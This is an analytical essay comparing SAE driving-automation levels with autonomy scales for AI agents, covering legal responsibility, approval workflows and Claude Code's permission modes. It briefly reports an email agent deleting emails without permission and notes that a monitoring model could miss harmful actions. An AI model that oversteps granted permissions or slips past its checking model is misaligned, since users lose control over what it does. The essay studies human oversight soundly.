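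The person also loses some power to override the system at this boundary. A Level 3 system must hand over control as soon as the user asks, because the user may have noticed a fault that it can't detect. A Level 4 system may delay. For example, if it is driving in a fast, closely spaced convoy, it can leave the convoy before handing over control, since a human might not be able to drive safely in one. Designers may prevent the user of a Level 4 system from taking over at all if that reduces the risk of a crash. None of the five questions covers this, although a person who wants to stay in charge would probably care about it more than about who controls the speed.

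The boundary between levels 3 and 4 therefore looks like the better candidate for effective autonomy, because above it driving doesn't depend on the user's judgement even in an emergency. It also seems close to the point where a person can no longer take over competently. But the standard includes competence in its definition of a "fallback-ready user", who is "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle" and receptive to a request to take over. It has no level for a person who is supposed to take over and can't, and only takeover experiments can show how common such people are.

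Remote operators complicate this further. Wendling describes a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one, which it can only pass by crossing into the oncoming lane. If someone in a control centre steers it past with a joystick, the vehicle is at Level 3. If that person instead sends it instructions and it steers itself, it is at Level 4, even though a human still made the potentially fatal decision to cross.

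### The objection to Level 3

Level 3 is the most contested of the six levels. Kim and colleagues cite an attempt by Inagaki and Sheridan, a co-author of the 1978 scale, to address how Level 3 treats the driver's authority. Inagaki and Sheridan argued that under the 2016 edition of the standard, a Level 3 car would ask the driver to take over within a certain number of seconds and then disengage, leaving nobody driving if the driver didn't respond.

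They compare the expected value of different requests. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over, *a* the benefit if the driver does, and *c* the harm from a moving car that nobody controls. The basic request is then worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. If the car instead disengages only once the driver has taken over, and otherwise attempts a safe stop with benefit *b*, the request is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The difference is (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), so the second request is better whenever the driver might not respond. If 95 drivers in 100 take over, the basic request leaves five moving cars with nobody in control, while the second has those five attempt a safe stop.

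They also considered a request that the driver can refuse. In the basic system, a driver who doesn't feel able to take over can signal this only by doing nothing until the system disengages. Refusing would instead make the car stop itself. If two of the five unresponsive drivers refused, three cars would be left without control instead of five.

The comparison assumes that drivers respond equally often to the basic request and the safer one, since both give them the same information and the same time. This may overstate the safer request's advantage, because drivers who know that the car can manage without them may be slower to put down their phones. The advantage would probably remain, though smaller, given how dangerous an uncontrolled car is.

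Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that either a level was missing between 3 and 4 or Level 3 needed to be redefined so that the system performs the fallback when the driver fails to.

The 2021 edition and Wendling's comments on it partly answer these critics, though neither names them. Wendling said that handing over the driving in a safety-critical moment "doesn't make sense". In her view, a Level 3 car has to manage the urgent part itself and hand over afterwards. The 2021 edition also describes a "failure mitigation strategy", in which a car whose user hasn't responded brakes to a stop in its lane and turns on its hazard lights. Wendling rejected the idea of a missing level, insisting that "there are no in-betweens". A feature that asks the driver to take over but can always stop safely without them is Level 4, and one that can only sometimes do so is Level 3.

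This gives every feature a place on the scale, which answers the claim that the scale has a gap. The safety concern remains because failure mitigation is optional and falls outside the levels. A system that stops the car when its user is asleep and one that just disengages can both be Level 3.

### Manufacturers assign the levels

Under Section 8.2 of the SAE standard, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it intends the feature to do, not on measurement. A Level 3 user who has, in the standard's words, "improperly fallen asleep" is therefore still the fallback-ready user. Taken literally, this contradicts the definition, which requires the user to be receptive. It makes sense if "fallback-ready user" is the name of a role, just as a night guard who has dozed off is still the guard on duty.

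According to the same section, no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level. This follows from what the levels mean, since a Level 3 system and a Level 4 system could drive identically for thousands of kilometres and differ only in whether the manufacturer is counting on a person to step in when something breaks. Similarly, a Level 5 system that gets stuck on one road doesn't automatically drop to Level 4, because its designers still meant it to drive everywhere.

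A car's SAE level can understate or overstate how autonomous it is in practice. If a driver falls asleep with a Level 2 feature on, their assigned role is still to drive, but what happens next depends entirely on the machine. If a company tests a Level 4 prototype with an alert driver who grabs the wheel whenever it makes a mistake, the prototype is still Level 4 because the company intends to remove the driver eventually. But its safety currently depends heavily on that driver's informed judgement, so the Level 2 car is in effect the more autonomous of the two.

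All of this is reasonable in a shared vocabulary. Manufacturers have to explain the driver's job in the owner's manual before the first trip, and regulators have to know which rules apply before the car is on sale. Neither could use a level that changed whenever the driver glanced at a phone. A fixed role also makes it possible to hold drivers to their duties, which they could otherwise escape through neglect, such as by falling asleep.

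A test of actual control would have to give a different result when the driver falls asleep, but the committee deliberately designed the SAE levels not to change when that happens. Wendling acknowledges that the standard is "a convention" and could have been different.

Cars can collect some evidence about the role a driver actually plays. Wendling mentions that Tesla used to check drivers' attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, which people defeated by hanging a weight on it, and that the company announced in 2021 that it would use a camera facing the driver. The camera gives much better evidence that somebody is watching the road, but Tesla's Autopilot remained a Level 2 feature after the change.

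### Why the standard avoids the word "autonomous"

SAE International advises against calling driving automation at any level "autonomous". Robotics researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but it came to mean anything automated. The word also leaves unclear whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles. SAE would call a car that does "cooperative". In law, autonomy means self-government, which even the most advanced driving system lacks because it follows its algorithms and "the commands of users".

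SAE J3016 avoids the term "control" for similar reasons. Telling drivers that they don't "have control" could suggest that they have lost all authority over the car, when it might only mean that software is turning the wheel.

The remark about obeying users holds only if the driving task excludes choosing the destination. A person who tells a Level 5 car to go to the airport has made the decision that matters most to them, much like the homeowner who sets a thermostat. On this view, even a car that never needs a driver could be a tool under human direction.

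Software can make this choice too. The standard notes that in a fleet of delivery or ride-hailing vehicles, software may set the timing, route and even destination of trips, following purposes set by whoever runs the fleet. This does not change the level. A car that goes where its passenger tells it and a car that chooses its next destination could both be at Level 4, although the second makes a decision that the first leaves to a person. The difference hardly matters for road safety, because a car that brakes for pedestrians does so wherever it is going. But it matters a great deal for the question of autonomy, because a car can reach the highest driving level without any change in who sets its goals, and who sets them can change at any level that permits driverless trips.

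### From the driver's role to legal responsibility

The standard describes its levels as technical, not legal, but lawmakers need a line between human drivers and machines, and the standard already provided one. Some US states, for example, have defined "autonomous" vehicles roughly as those at Level 3 and above.

China is writing a similar line into national law. Its legislature gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). If a car broke a traffic rule with its autonomous driving function on, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation. When the function is off, or when the car only has driver assistance, the rules for conventional vehicles would apply, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road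 Traffic Safety Law* (2026).

The draft defines an autonomous vehicle as one that performs the whole dynamic driving task in place of the driver under its design conditions, while driver assistance performs only part of it. This is almost exactly the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, defends it in *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026), an article from the business news outlet Yicai. Zheng argues that from Level 3 upwards, actual control has moved from the driver to the system, so it would be unfair to keep blaming the driver.

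Manufacturers, who hold most of the evidence, would have to prove any claim that a violation was unrelated to the function. They would also have to ensure that nobody can activate the function outside its design conditions, 吴 (2026) reported for Beijing News in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律*.

The draft leaves a difficult case for later. A Level 3 user might sleep through a takeover request, and the car might then stop in a live lane. If the function is still on, the manufacturer would be held responsible for the violation, even though the user neglected their only duty. Zheng Fei expects implementing regulations to supply the details. The rule concerns traffic violations, so it doesn't by itself settle who would pay damages or face criminal charges after a death.

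Below the line, Chinese courts have been strict with drivers. *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* (2026), a column in Economic Daily (经济日报), describes two fatal crashes. In one, in May 2026, a van overturned on a motorway near Huzhou, and a passer-by stopped and broke a window to free its driver. The two had just reached the central barrier when another car hit the rescuer at 106 km/h. Its driver, Wang, had turned on assisted cruising at 110 km/h and was looking down at a phone. The court sentenced Wang to a year and nine months in prison, with more than 2 million yuan in compensation.

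The other crash happened in Suzhou in March 2025. A driver with a burst tyre had pulled over and was putting out a warning triangle about 50 metres behind the car when another car, with its navigation assistance on, drove straight into them. According to the judgment, the Level 2 system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles. Liang, the driver of the second car, received a suspended sentence of 11 months and had to pay more than 600,000 yuan on top of the insurance.

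In the last seconds before the Huzhou crash, nobody's informed judgement determined what the car did, so it had effective autonomy even at Level 2. The court was still right to treat Wang as the driver, because Wang had a duty to watch the road and the car was only supposed to help. But Wang was responsible for failing to steer, so being responsible is poor evidence that someone is steering. A company that keeps a human responsible for an automated system may have decided who takes the blame without ensuring that anyone is in control.

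Wendling told SAE International that Germany had already written into law the principle that a car can't hand over the driving in a safety- and time-critical situation. China's draft settles who is responsible for what the car does while the function is on, whereas the German rule, as she describes it, limits when the car may hand back the driving. That limit protects the conditions in which a person's judgement could still make a difference, though neither rule can guarantee that the person will drive well after taking over.

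### Level 2 features that look like Level 3

A legal line between Levels 2 and 3 gives manufacturers a reason to stay just below it. S&P Global analysts report that many carmakers have Level 3 systems that could work at up to 130 km/h, but that some won't sell them because most national regulators haven't clarified who would be liable. Many are instead building cars with advanced Level 2 features, unofficially called "L2+", that a software update could later raise to Level 3. Since the manufacturer assigns the level, it can keep the driver responsible even if the system rarely needs the driver to intervene.

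"There is no such thing as Level 2-Plus," Wendling said, because a person either has to keep watching the road or doesn't. She thought that a company claiming Level 3 for a Level 2 feature would face serious liability and that its competitors would expose it. These risks give companies a good reason not to overstate a feature's level in official documents, but they do less to stop a company from calling the feature Level 2 in the manual while advertising it as something more.

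Economic Daily's column complains about this. It reports that more than 70 percent of new passenger cars in China have Level 2 features, and that some companies advertise them with phrases such as "zero takeovers for the whole journey" and "hands-off driving". Online reviewers add videos of people driving without their hands on the wheel or their eyes on the road. After enough uneventful trips, drivers start to believe what the ads and videos suggest.

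The problem also exists outside China. In March 2022, the US carmakers' trade association, Auto Innovators (2022), wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers over what the driver has to do at Level 2. Kim and colleagues cite a survey, taken before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. They also point to newer Level 2 systems that work with the driver's hands off the wheel and may start lane changes themselves. Drivers can find such systems very hard to tell apart from Level 3.

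The line between Level 2 and Level 3 is clear in the definitions because it depends on what the person is supposed to do, but it is hard to see on the road because the car does nearly the same things at both levels. If a software update raised a car from "L2+" to Level 3 overnight, its owner might notice no difference in how it steered, braked or changed lanes. Yet looking at a phone while the car drove, which could have led to a prison sentence the day before, would now be an ordinary way to use the car.

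## Where do scales for AI agents put the line?

All cars are used for driving, so the SAE committee could define its levels by how much of the dynamic driving task the system does. AI agents have no equivalent shared task. The same agent might compare flights and delete files, so researchers have had to base their scales for agents on something else, and they have chosen different things. Some grade the user's role. Others grade what the agent can do, what its owner allows, whether it recognises its own limits, or how developers have set up its software. One agent can be near the top of one of these scales and at the bottom of another.

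### Grading the user's role

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's design decision and define its five levels by what the user does. To show that the level is a choice, they describe one agent at every level, with the same model, tools, computer and request. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

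| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summarises documents and completes code | Direct everything, since the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
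| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks which literature to explore and checks its references with the user | Comment, pause the agent and ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments, chooses the data, and stops only for things like logins and a final check of the format | Approve or reject, and choose beforehand which actions need approval |
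| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and works around any obstacle | Read the logs or shut the agent down |

The user's share of the work shrinks gradually from level to level, but some controls disappear abruptly. A level 2 user who spots a bad source can take over and replace it. A level 3 user may not be able to do this directly and may have to ask the agent for the change. At level 4, the agent also stops asking open questions. Where a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, a level 4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm.

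Where the line falls on this scale depends on which decisions count as consequential. Choosing the evidence may well be the most important decision in a research report, and a level 4 agent does it without consulting anyone, which would put the line between levels 3 and 4. If only actions such as using a password count, the user still decides at level 4, and the line is between levels 4 and 5. But an example from Feng and colleagues suggests that the difference between levels 4 and 5 can be small. They argue that an agent that can earn money on its own and one that needs a user's approval to do so pose similar risks if a simple approval is enough.

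The framework's definition of a "user" causes a different problem. A user is whoever makes the initial request, and that can be another AI agent. A research agent could therefore be at level 1, the lowest level of autonomy, because a second agent directs its every step. If nobody directs the second agent, no human is steering either of them. This is a reasonable way to describe systems made of many agents, but someone looking for human control has to trace the chain of requests back to a person before the level is informative.

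An outsider can partly check an agent's level by looking for the controls that level requires, such as a way to take over at level 2 or an off switch at level 5. It is harder to find out whether anyone uses those controls, and Feng and colleagues leave rubber-stamping at the approver level as an open question. They also ask how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If it can't, even a careful approver won't be shown some important decisions.

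Others have adopted the scale with small changes that affect human control. In the original, the level 5 user can intervene only by using an off switch. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the levels for public authorities and other regulated organisations, and their level 5 supervisor "monitors and can intervene". In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, the level 5 user can only monitor. An auditor who reads "level 5" on a form would have to find out which version the company meant.

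Safin and Balta also apply the levels to single steps of a workflow. Adding a fixed stop for human review moves a step towards level 4, and removing the stop moves it towards level 5. An agent that prepares permit decisions could therefore be at level 4 when it writes to the official record and at level 5 for everything before that, including the choice of which facts the official sees.

### How role differs from reach

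Feng and colleagues' calculator agent has a lot of autonomy, but it has little agency because it has only one tool. Safin and Balta turn agency into a separate five-level scale. At the bottom, an agent can only reason about text that someone gives it. In the middle, it can read outside sources but not change them. At the top, it can make payments or submit final documents, both of which are hard to undo.

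One objection is that autonomy and agency can't be set independently in practice. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct its mistakes, so the less it should be able to do. For example, an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal dashboard can run almost without supervision because it can't alter any official record. This is a good argument about which combinations are sensible, but it doesn't show that autonomy and agency are the same thing. A careless company could still give an unsupervised agent the power to make payments.

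Reach matters for steering because it helps to determine which of an agent's actions are consequential. It doesn't show who decides on them.

### Grading what the agent can do

Google DeepMind published an early scale of this kind in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It grades AI systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. The performance levels compare a system with skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody.

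They also set out levels of autonomy, in which the AI is successively a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. Feng and colleagues also use the name "consultant", but for the user rather than the AI. Only the lowest level here is labelled a tool, but a chatbot that answers only when someone consults it is also a tool by the definition used here, as long as the person makes an informed decision about what to do with the answer.

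Morris and colleagues treated autonomy as a choice made when deploying a system, with greater capability making more levels available. Feng and colleagues think this suggests that powerful capabilities are useful mainly at the higher levels, although a very capable model can also make a good level 1 assistant. The 2023 levels are now mostly of historical interest. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes them as a first step and proposes measuring cognitive abilities instead.

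*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the six SAE levels to agents of every kind and replaces the driver with a "principal", usually the person or group the agent works for. At A.0 the system can do only what the principal dictates. At A.2 it can carry out a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 it can do most tasks independently and needs the principal's input only for "critical determinations". At A.4 it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it can do everything with no oversight or control.

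The boundary between A.2 and A.3, where the principal no longer has to be ready at every moment, corresponds to the bright line between SAE Levels 2 and 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves say the principal loses control at A.5. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are both significantly limited and robustly aligned with what people want.

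Automation levels are harder to test for agents than for cars. The SAE standard defines both the driving task and the conditions, so an inspector can check whether a car handles a particular motorway in the rain. Nobody has a list of "all tasks" for a general-purpose agent, so an inspector would have to write one first, and a longer list would lower the agent's level. The level descriptions also combine what the system can do with what the principal does. If an agent could run a warehouse alone but its owner watches every move, its ability fits A.5 but the owner's role fits A.2.

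Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate autonomy from "efficacy", which is how much an agent can change the world. Their efficacy grades combine the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it works in. In a "mediated" environment, the agent affects the world only through people. An agent with comprehensive impact through people gets E.4, the same grade as a robot with intermediate impact on physical objects. An efficacy grade would better describe the hypothetical sepsis system, which never gives a drug but may determine which drugs hundreds of patients receive. However, the grade doesn't show whether the doctors in between are exercising any judgement.

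### Measuring autonomy by unaided success

The most precise capability scale treats autonomy as a number. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define it as the most complex task an agent can complete from start to finish without help, at a success rate the evaluator considers good enough. They point out that a system might fully automate a small task, such as writing a standard sorting routine, but only assist with a bigger one, such as preparing a lecture on algorithms.

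To measure complexity, they take the record of an agent's clicks and keystrokes and group these into meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts in a document. A task's complexity *k* is the number of the smallest such steps it contains. If SR(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity *k*, and *H* is the required success rate, then

autonomy = max {*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 95 percent of one-step tasks, 90 percent of two-step tasks, 82 percent of three-step tasks and 65 percent of four-step tasks. Its autonomy is 3 if the required success rate is 80 percent, but only 2 if the evaluator requires 90 percent.

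The formula counts only the highest complexity at which the agent passes, so an agent that fails half of its one-step tasks but passes at three steps still gets a 3. This could happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled particularly with the simpler tasks when a job involved finding information or coordinating with others. Their measure of complexity is also approximate. When they had a language model compare pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels, it rated the supposedly harder task as more complex in 82.6 percent of cases.

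Outsiders can check this kind of autonomy more easily than any other, because anyone with records of an agent's work can repeat the calculation. It is also useful because, if an agent falls short of 80 percent on a whole programming project, the user can split the project into parts and hand those over separately. But the formula doesn't include a person, so it has no natural place for a line between tools and autonomous systems. A regulator could draw one at ten steps, but that would miss a one-step bank transfer that costs someone their savings and include a twelve-step job that could at worst produce a badly designed slide.

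### One agent, two opposite answers

Suppose the research agent can complete a 30-step report unaided nine times out of ten, well above the required rate. A university gives it to students learning to do research and sets it up as a level 1 assistant that suggests search terms, summarises whatever the student highlights and otherwise waits.

The agent's autonomy is at least 30 on the scale of Wang and colleagues, which would put it near the top of most rankings, but it is at the lowest level on the scale of Feng and colleagues. Both results are correct, because the first scale measures what the agent could do if left alone and the second measures how closely people supervise it. The calculator agent does only one-step sums but runs at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, so the two scales would rank the two agents in opposite orders.

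The role scale better captures who is steering, because the student decides what the report argues. But the capability score reveals a risk that the role scale misses. The university could turn the assistant into a level 5 agent by changing a few settings, with no new technology. An agent that loses its way after three steps could not be expected to produce a usable report after the same change.

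### Grading what the owner allows

Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, criticise the role scale for giving organisations no procedure for choosing a level. Their own framework has one scale for capability and another for permission. Reviewers rate a system's capability from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation by itself. This rating limits the system's permission level, so a C4 system can't go above A4. The reviewers then consider the risks and lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, where people call the agent for one small task at a time, the system needs a redesign.

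They applied this to an assistant for oil field engineers, who have to review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. The assistant can query databases and run calculations by itself, which makes it C3, but the company allows it only to advise. Its mistakes would be hard to catch because there is often nothing to check its answers against, and wrongly sized equipment can't be corrected once it is down a well. The company lets its data engineering agent act, with a supervisor watching, because people can verify that agent's output and reverse its repairs.

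On the permission scale, people must watch an agent at A3 ("eyes on") but no longer have to at A4 ("mind on"). No boundary between levels marks the point at which an agent can act without approval. A3 includes agents that need approval for every action as well as agents that can act without it because their actions are reversible or the company has a way to limit the damage.

Grading permission is useful for holding an organisation to its own decisions. Somebody has to grant permission, so there should be a record that an auditor can compare with the controls in the software. The data engineering agent, for example, has a cap on how many times it can repeat a step and a log that nobody can alter. Without such controls, permission is just an instruction that an agent can violate, as Summer Yue's email agent did when it deleted emails without permission.

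*Soei* (2026) proposes making a coding agent's permissions depend on evidence. An agent might begin by suggesting changes that a human applies and eventually be allowed to release software by itself. It moves up only for a particular class of task, and only if its test results are good enough. It moves down automatically if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. This makes capability part of the decision again, but all of the evidence is about the agent and its records, so an agent would keep its level even if the person reviewing its work had stopped paying attention.

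### Grading whether the system knows its limits

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) models a scale on the driving levels but focuses more on who decides when a human should step in. A grammar checker that suggests corrections is at L1. A robot vacuum cleaner that works alone until it meets a new obstacle is at L2. At L3, the system decides when to transfer control to a person. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself and calls the surgeon if it detects unexpected bleeding. At L4, the system has full autonomy within set constraints, and a human can override it. At L5, it needs no human oversight.

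The line could go between L2 and L3. From L3 upwards, a person applies their judgement only if the machine detects that it needs them to, or if they notice a problem first. For example, if a surgical robot misses bleeding while the surgeon is looking elsewhere, the surgeon's skill makes no difference.

It would be strange, though, to treat L3 as the dangerous side of this line. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which Mirsky co-authored, put a group of OpenClaw agents at L2. These agents had a great deal of freedom and could send emails, run commands on their computers and manage files. They weren't at L3 because they lacked a safety feature, the ability to reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owners. On this reading, an L3 agent has to monitor its own limits and hand over proactively, so getting stuck and waiting doesn't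 count as a handover. Teaching these agents to ask for help would have raised their level of autonomy and given their owners more control.

The scale also allows a machine to overrule a person at a very low level of autonomy. Mirsky argues that good AI teammates should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk in front of a car. One example is a grammar checker at L1, the level named "support", that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The user may have been wrong, but if a lawyer read the suggestion, understood it and rejected it for a good reason, the document no longer depends on the lawyer's informed decision. The grammar checker then has effective autonomy over that sentence.

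To check whether a system recognises its limits, a tester has to give it tasks that are beyond it and see whether it hands over in time. This is manageable for a surgical robot, because surgeons know what usually goes wrong with stitches, but much harder for a general-purpose agent, because the tester would have to anticipate the kinds of task it fails at. Safin and Balta call this handover escalation. One way to build it is to have the agent stop when its confidence in an answer drops below a threshold, though such an agent would not stop when it is confidently wrong. Safin and Balta warn that users will lose trust in an agent that stops too often or doesn't explain why.

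### Grading the software

The scales so far depend on watching an agent or trusting its owner. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried reading the code instead. They graded applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, on five attributes. They graded impact by what actions the agent can take and how closed off its environment is. They graded oversight by how freely several agents can interact, whether the agents consult a human, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

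Each AutoGen agent has a setting called `human_input_mode`, with three possible values. On "always", the agent asks for human input after every step. On "terminate", it asks the user only about when to stop. On "never", it runs without asking. This makes the line between approval and no approval clear, and an inspector can find it without running the agent or risking any harm.

Three researchers graded ten applications in this way. Seven got the highest autonomy grade for human input because they never consult the user, and two got the lowest. Eight could run arbitrary code. The graders agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed about as well on human input (0.65) but much less on which actions an agent could take (0.30), because developers can add custom tools that are hard to assess. The sample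 was small and all ten applications were built on one framework, so the results mainly show that the method is workable.

One of the applications, GPT-Academic, shows why a single overall grade would be misleading. It consults its user at every step, so it gets the lowest autonomy grade for human input, but it gets the highest for actions, environment and interaction between agents. The steps its user approves could do almost anything, both online and on the computer where it runs.

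The settings can also be misleading. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply, so the human can veto an action but doesn't have to approve it. In other applications, one agent talks to the human while many others, set to "never", work in the background. An inspector would find a human in the loop in the code, even though that person doesn't see most of the work.

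Cihon and colleagues raise a harder case, in which one agent asks for approval after every mouse click and another asks only after it has tried several ways to find some information. They don't think it is obvious which is more autonomous, because that may depend on the kind of action each approval covers. They also say that judging users' needs and competence is beyond their method. Similar limits would apply to the levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which rise as users provide less input and developers write less of the code.

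### Can an outsider test the user's role?

Feng and colleagues cite this work and object that code can't show how users and agents interact. They propose assisted evaluations instead, in which a helper gives an agent more and more assistance until it succeeds. They hope these could support "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate.

The test fits badly with the definition it is supposed to serve. They say that capability benchmarks alone can't measure autonomy, because it is a design decision. But the level in the test depends on how little help the agent needs to reach a success threshold *T*. Number the amounts of help from 0 (none) to 4 (the user operates the agent throughout), and let *S*(*h*) be the agent's success rate with help *h*. The result is then roughly

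level = 5 − min {*h* : *S*(*h*) ≥ *T*}.

The assisted evaluation is very close to the formula of Wang and colleagues, since both are based on the point at which an agent's success rate reaches a threshold. Wang and colleagues give no help and vary the difficulty of the tasks, while the assisted evaluation keeps the tasks fixed and varies the help. The round that decides whether an agent is at level 5 is simply a capability benchmark.

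Suppose the threshold is 90 percent, and the research agent scores 70 percent alone, 75 percent with approvals and 93 percent with advice. It gets level 3. The developer then switches to a better model and changes nothing else, and the agent scores 94 percent alone. It is now at level 5, although nobody has decided to involve the user less. On a harder set of reports, it could score lower and return to level 3.

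Feng and colleagues could best reply that the test should measure the agent as its developer built it, including any points where it has to stop and wait. They write that an evaluation should measure the "user involvement requested by an agent", and what an agent requests depends on its design. If the developer has made the agent wait for approval before it opens a database, it will fail the unaided round however capable it is, because it will still be waiting when the round ends. It therefore can't get level 5.

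On this reading, the test assigns an agent the lower of the level its developer designed and the level its abilities would earn. An agent designed for level 3 whose abilities would earn level 5 is therefore placed at level 3, which is the right result for a capable agent that is tightly restricted. The student's research assistant would correctly be placed at level 1.

The reply works only if the stops really stop the agent. An agent that asks for approval, gets no answer and carries on could pass the unaided round, though level 5 is arguably the right level for it. A more serious weakness is that the reply doesn't help with an agent that never asks and often fails. The test still gives that agent a lower level than its design warrants, so it understates autonomy in the cases where a user most needs to know about it.

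Evaluators could avoid this by separately reporting what the agent did when nobody answered its requests and how often it succeeded. This would take little extra work, because the procedure already requires the helper to log their involvement. It would also keep design distinct from capability, as the definition requires.

The approver level would still be a problem, because the helper in a test pays attention. Since the helper can be another AI system, evaluators could run the approval round twice, once with a helper that examines each request and once with one that always agrees. They would need to plant some bad proposals among the good ones, since otherwise a very reliable agent would do equally well both times. If the bad proposals got through only when the helper always agreed, then approval can make a difference on those tasks. Finding out whether an ordinary user's approval does would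 take records of what real users approve and reject.

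## What level is a coding agent whose user approves almost everything?

Coding agents have produced unusually detailed records of what people approve and reject. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, takes a request such as "fix the login page", then reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer until it finishes. By default, it used to ask the user before most of these steps. In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people had answered, and then changed the default to remove most of the questions.

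### One agent, two settings

Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's Manual and auto modes. In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files in the user's project without asking, but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, it does all of this without asking, and a second AI model checks its actions "instead of you". When the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

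From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode unless someone had already chosen another default. Large companies had to opt in at first, but current versions start in auto mode on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Users can switch back at any time, even mid-session.

The two settings are a good test for the scales because the model, the tools and the task can be identical in both. The table gives the most natural placement of each setting. The driving levels apply only by analogy.

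| Scale | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan–Verplank, 1 to 10 | 5: the computer acts if the person approves | 7: the computer acts and the person sees what it did |
| SAE, 0 to 5 | 2: the person has to pay attention throughout | 3: the person has to respond to a request to take over |
| User's role, 1 to 5 | 4: approver | 5: observer |

The Sheridan–Verplank placements are the least disputable. Manual mode fits level 5, except that reading files needs no approval. Auto mode fits level 7 better than level 6. A user watching the screen might stop a slow command in time, which would put that command at level 6, but nothing guarantees the user that time, and a user who is away sees only the results. The scale describes one person and one computer, and has no level for a computer that acts once another computer has agreed. Placing auto mode at level 7 treats the second computer's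 check as part of the machine, which seems right if the question is what the person contributes.

Supervising a car at SAE Level 2 is more demanding than using Claude Code in Manual mode. The car keeps moving while the driver thinks, but Claude Code waits at each prompt for as long as the user likes.

Auto mode's hand-back resembles the takeover request at SAE Level 3. However, if nobody answers Claude Code's request, it usually just leaves unfinished code, which is a safe stop and would suggest Level 4. Stopping halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database is less safe, so the level depends on the task.

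A Level 3 driver also resumes driving after the hand-back, while the Claude Code user only resumes approving actions. The hand-back depends on the number of blocked actions, so an agent will never trigger it if the check misses all of its harmful actions.

The SAE standard classifies a system by what the manufacturer expects of the person, so Anthropic's advice matters too. Anthropic presents auto mode as a way to leave the agent running for hours on large tasks, which rules out Level 2 for ordinary work. But it still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. This exception works rather like the limits of an operational design domain, outside which the user is supposed to be watching again.

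The user-role scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is the hardest to apply. Manual mode looks like level 4, where the user is an approver, but a level 1 agent, whose user is an operator, also acts only on request or with approval. The two levels differ in who does the planning. In the same manual mode, a user who dictates every edit is an operator, while one who types "fix the login page" and then approves each action is an approver.

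Auto mode is also hard to classify. A level 5 observer can only read the logs or shut the agent down. A Claude Code user can also interrupt with a correction, and the agent sometimes asks which of two approaches the user prefers, both of which are features of level 3. If those features place auto mode at level 3, it would be one level below Manual mode.

Developers have trouble with these roles as well. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) planned to use the five roles in a survey of people who work with coding agents. Pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

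### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93 percent. Anthropic suspects that many users are clicking by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this. Most prompts are for routine commands, and if only 3 in 100 deserve a refusal, someone who studies every prompt will also approve 97 percent. A test that plants commands users should refuse can distinguish careful users from careless ones.

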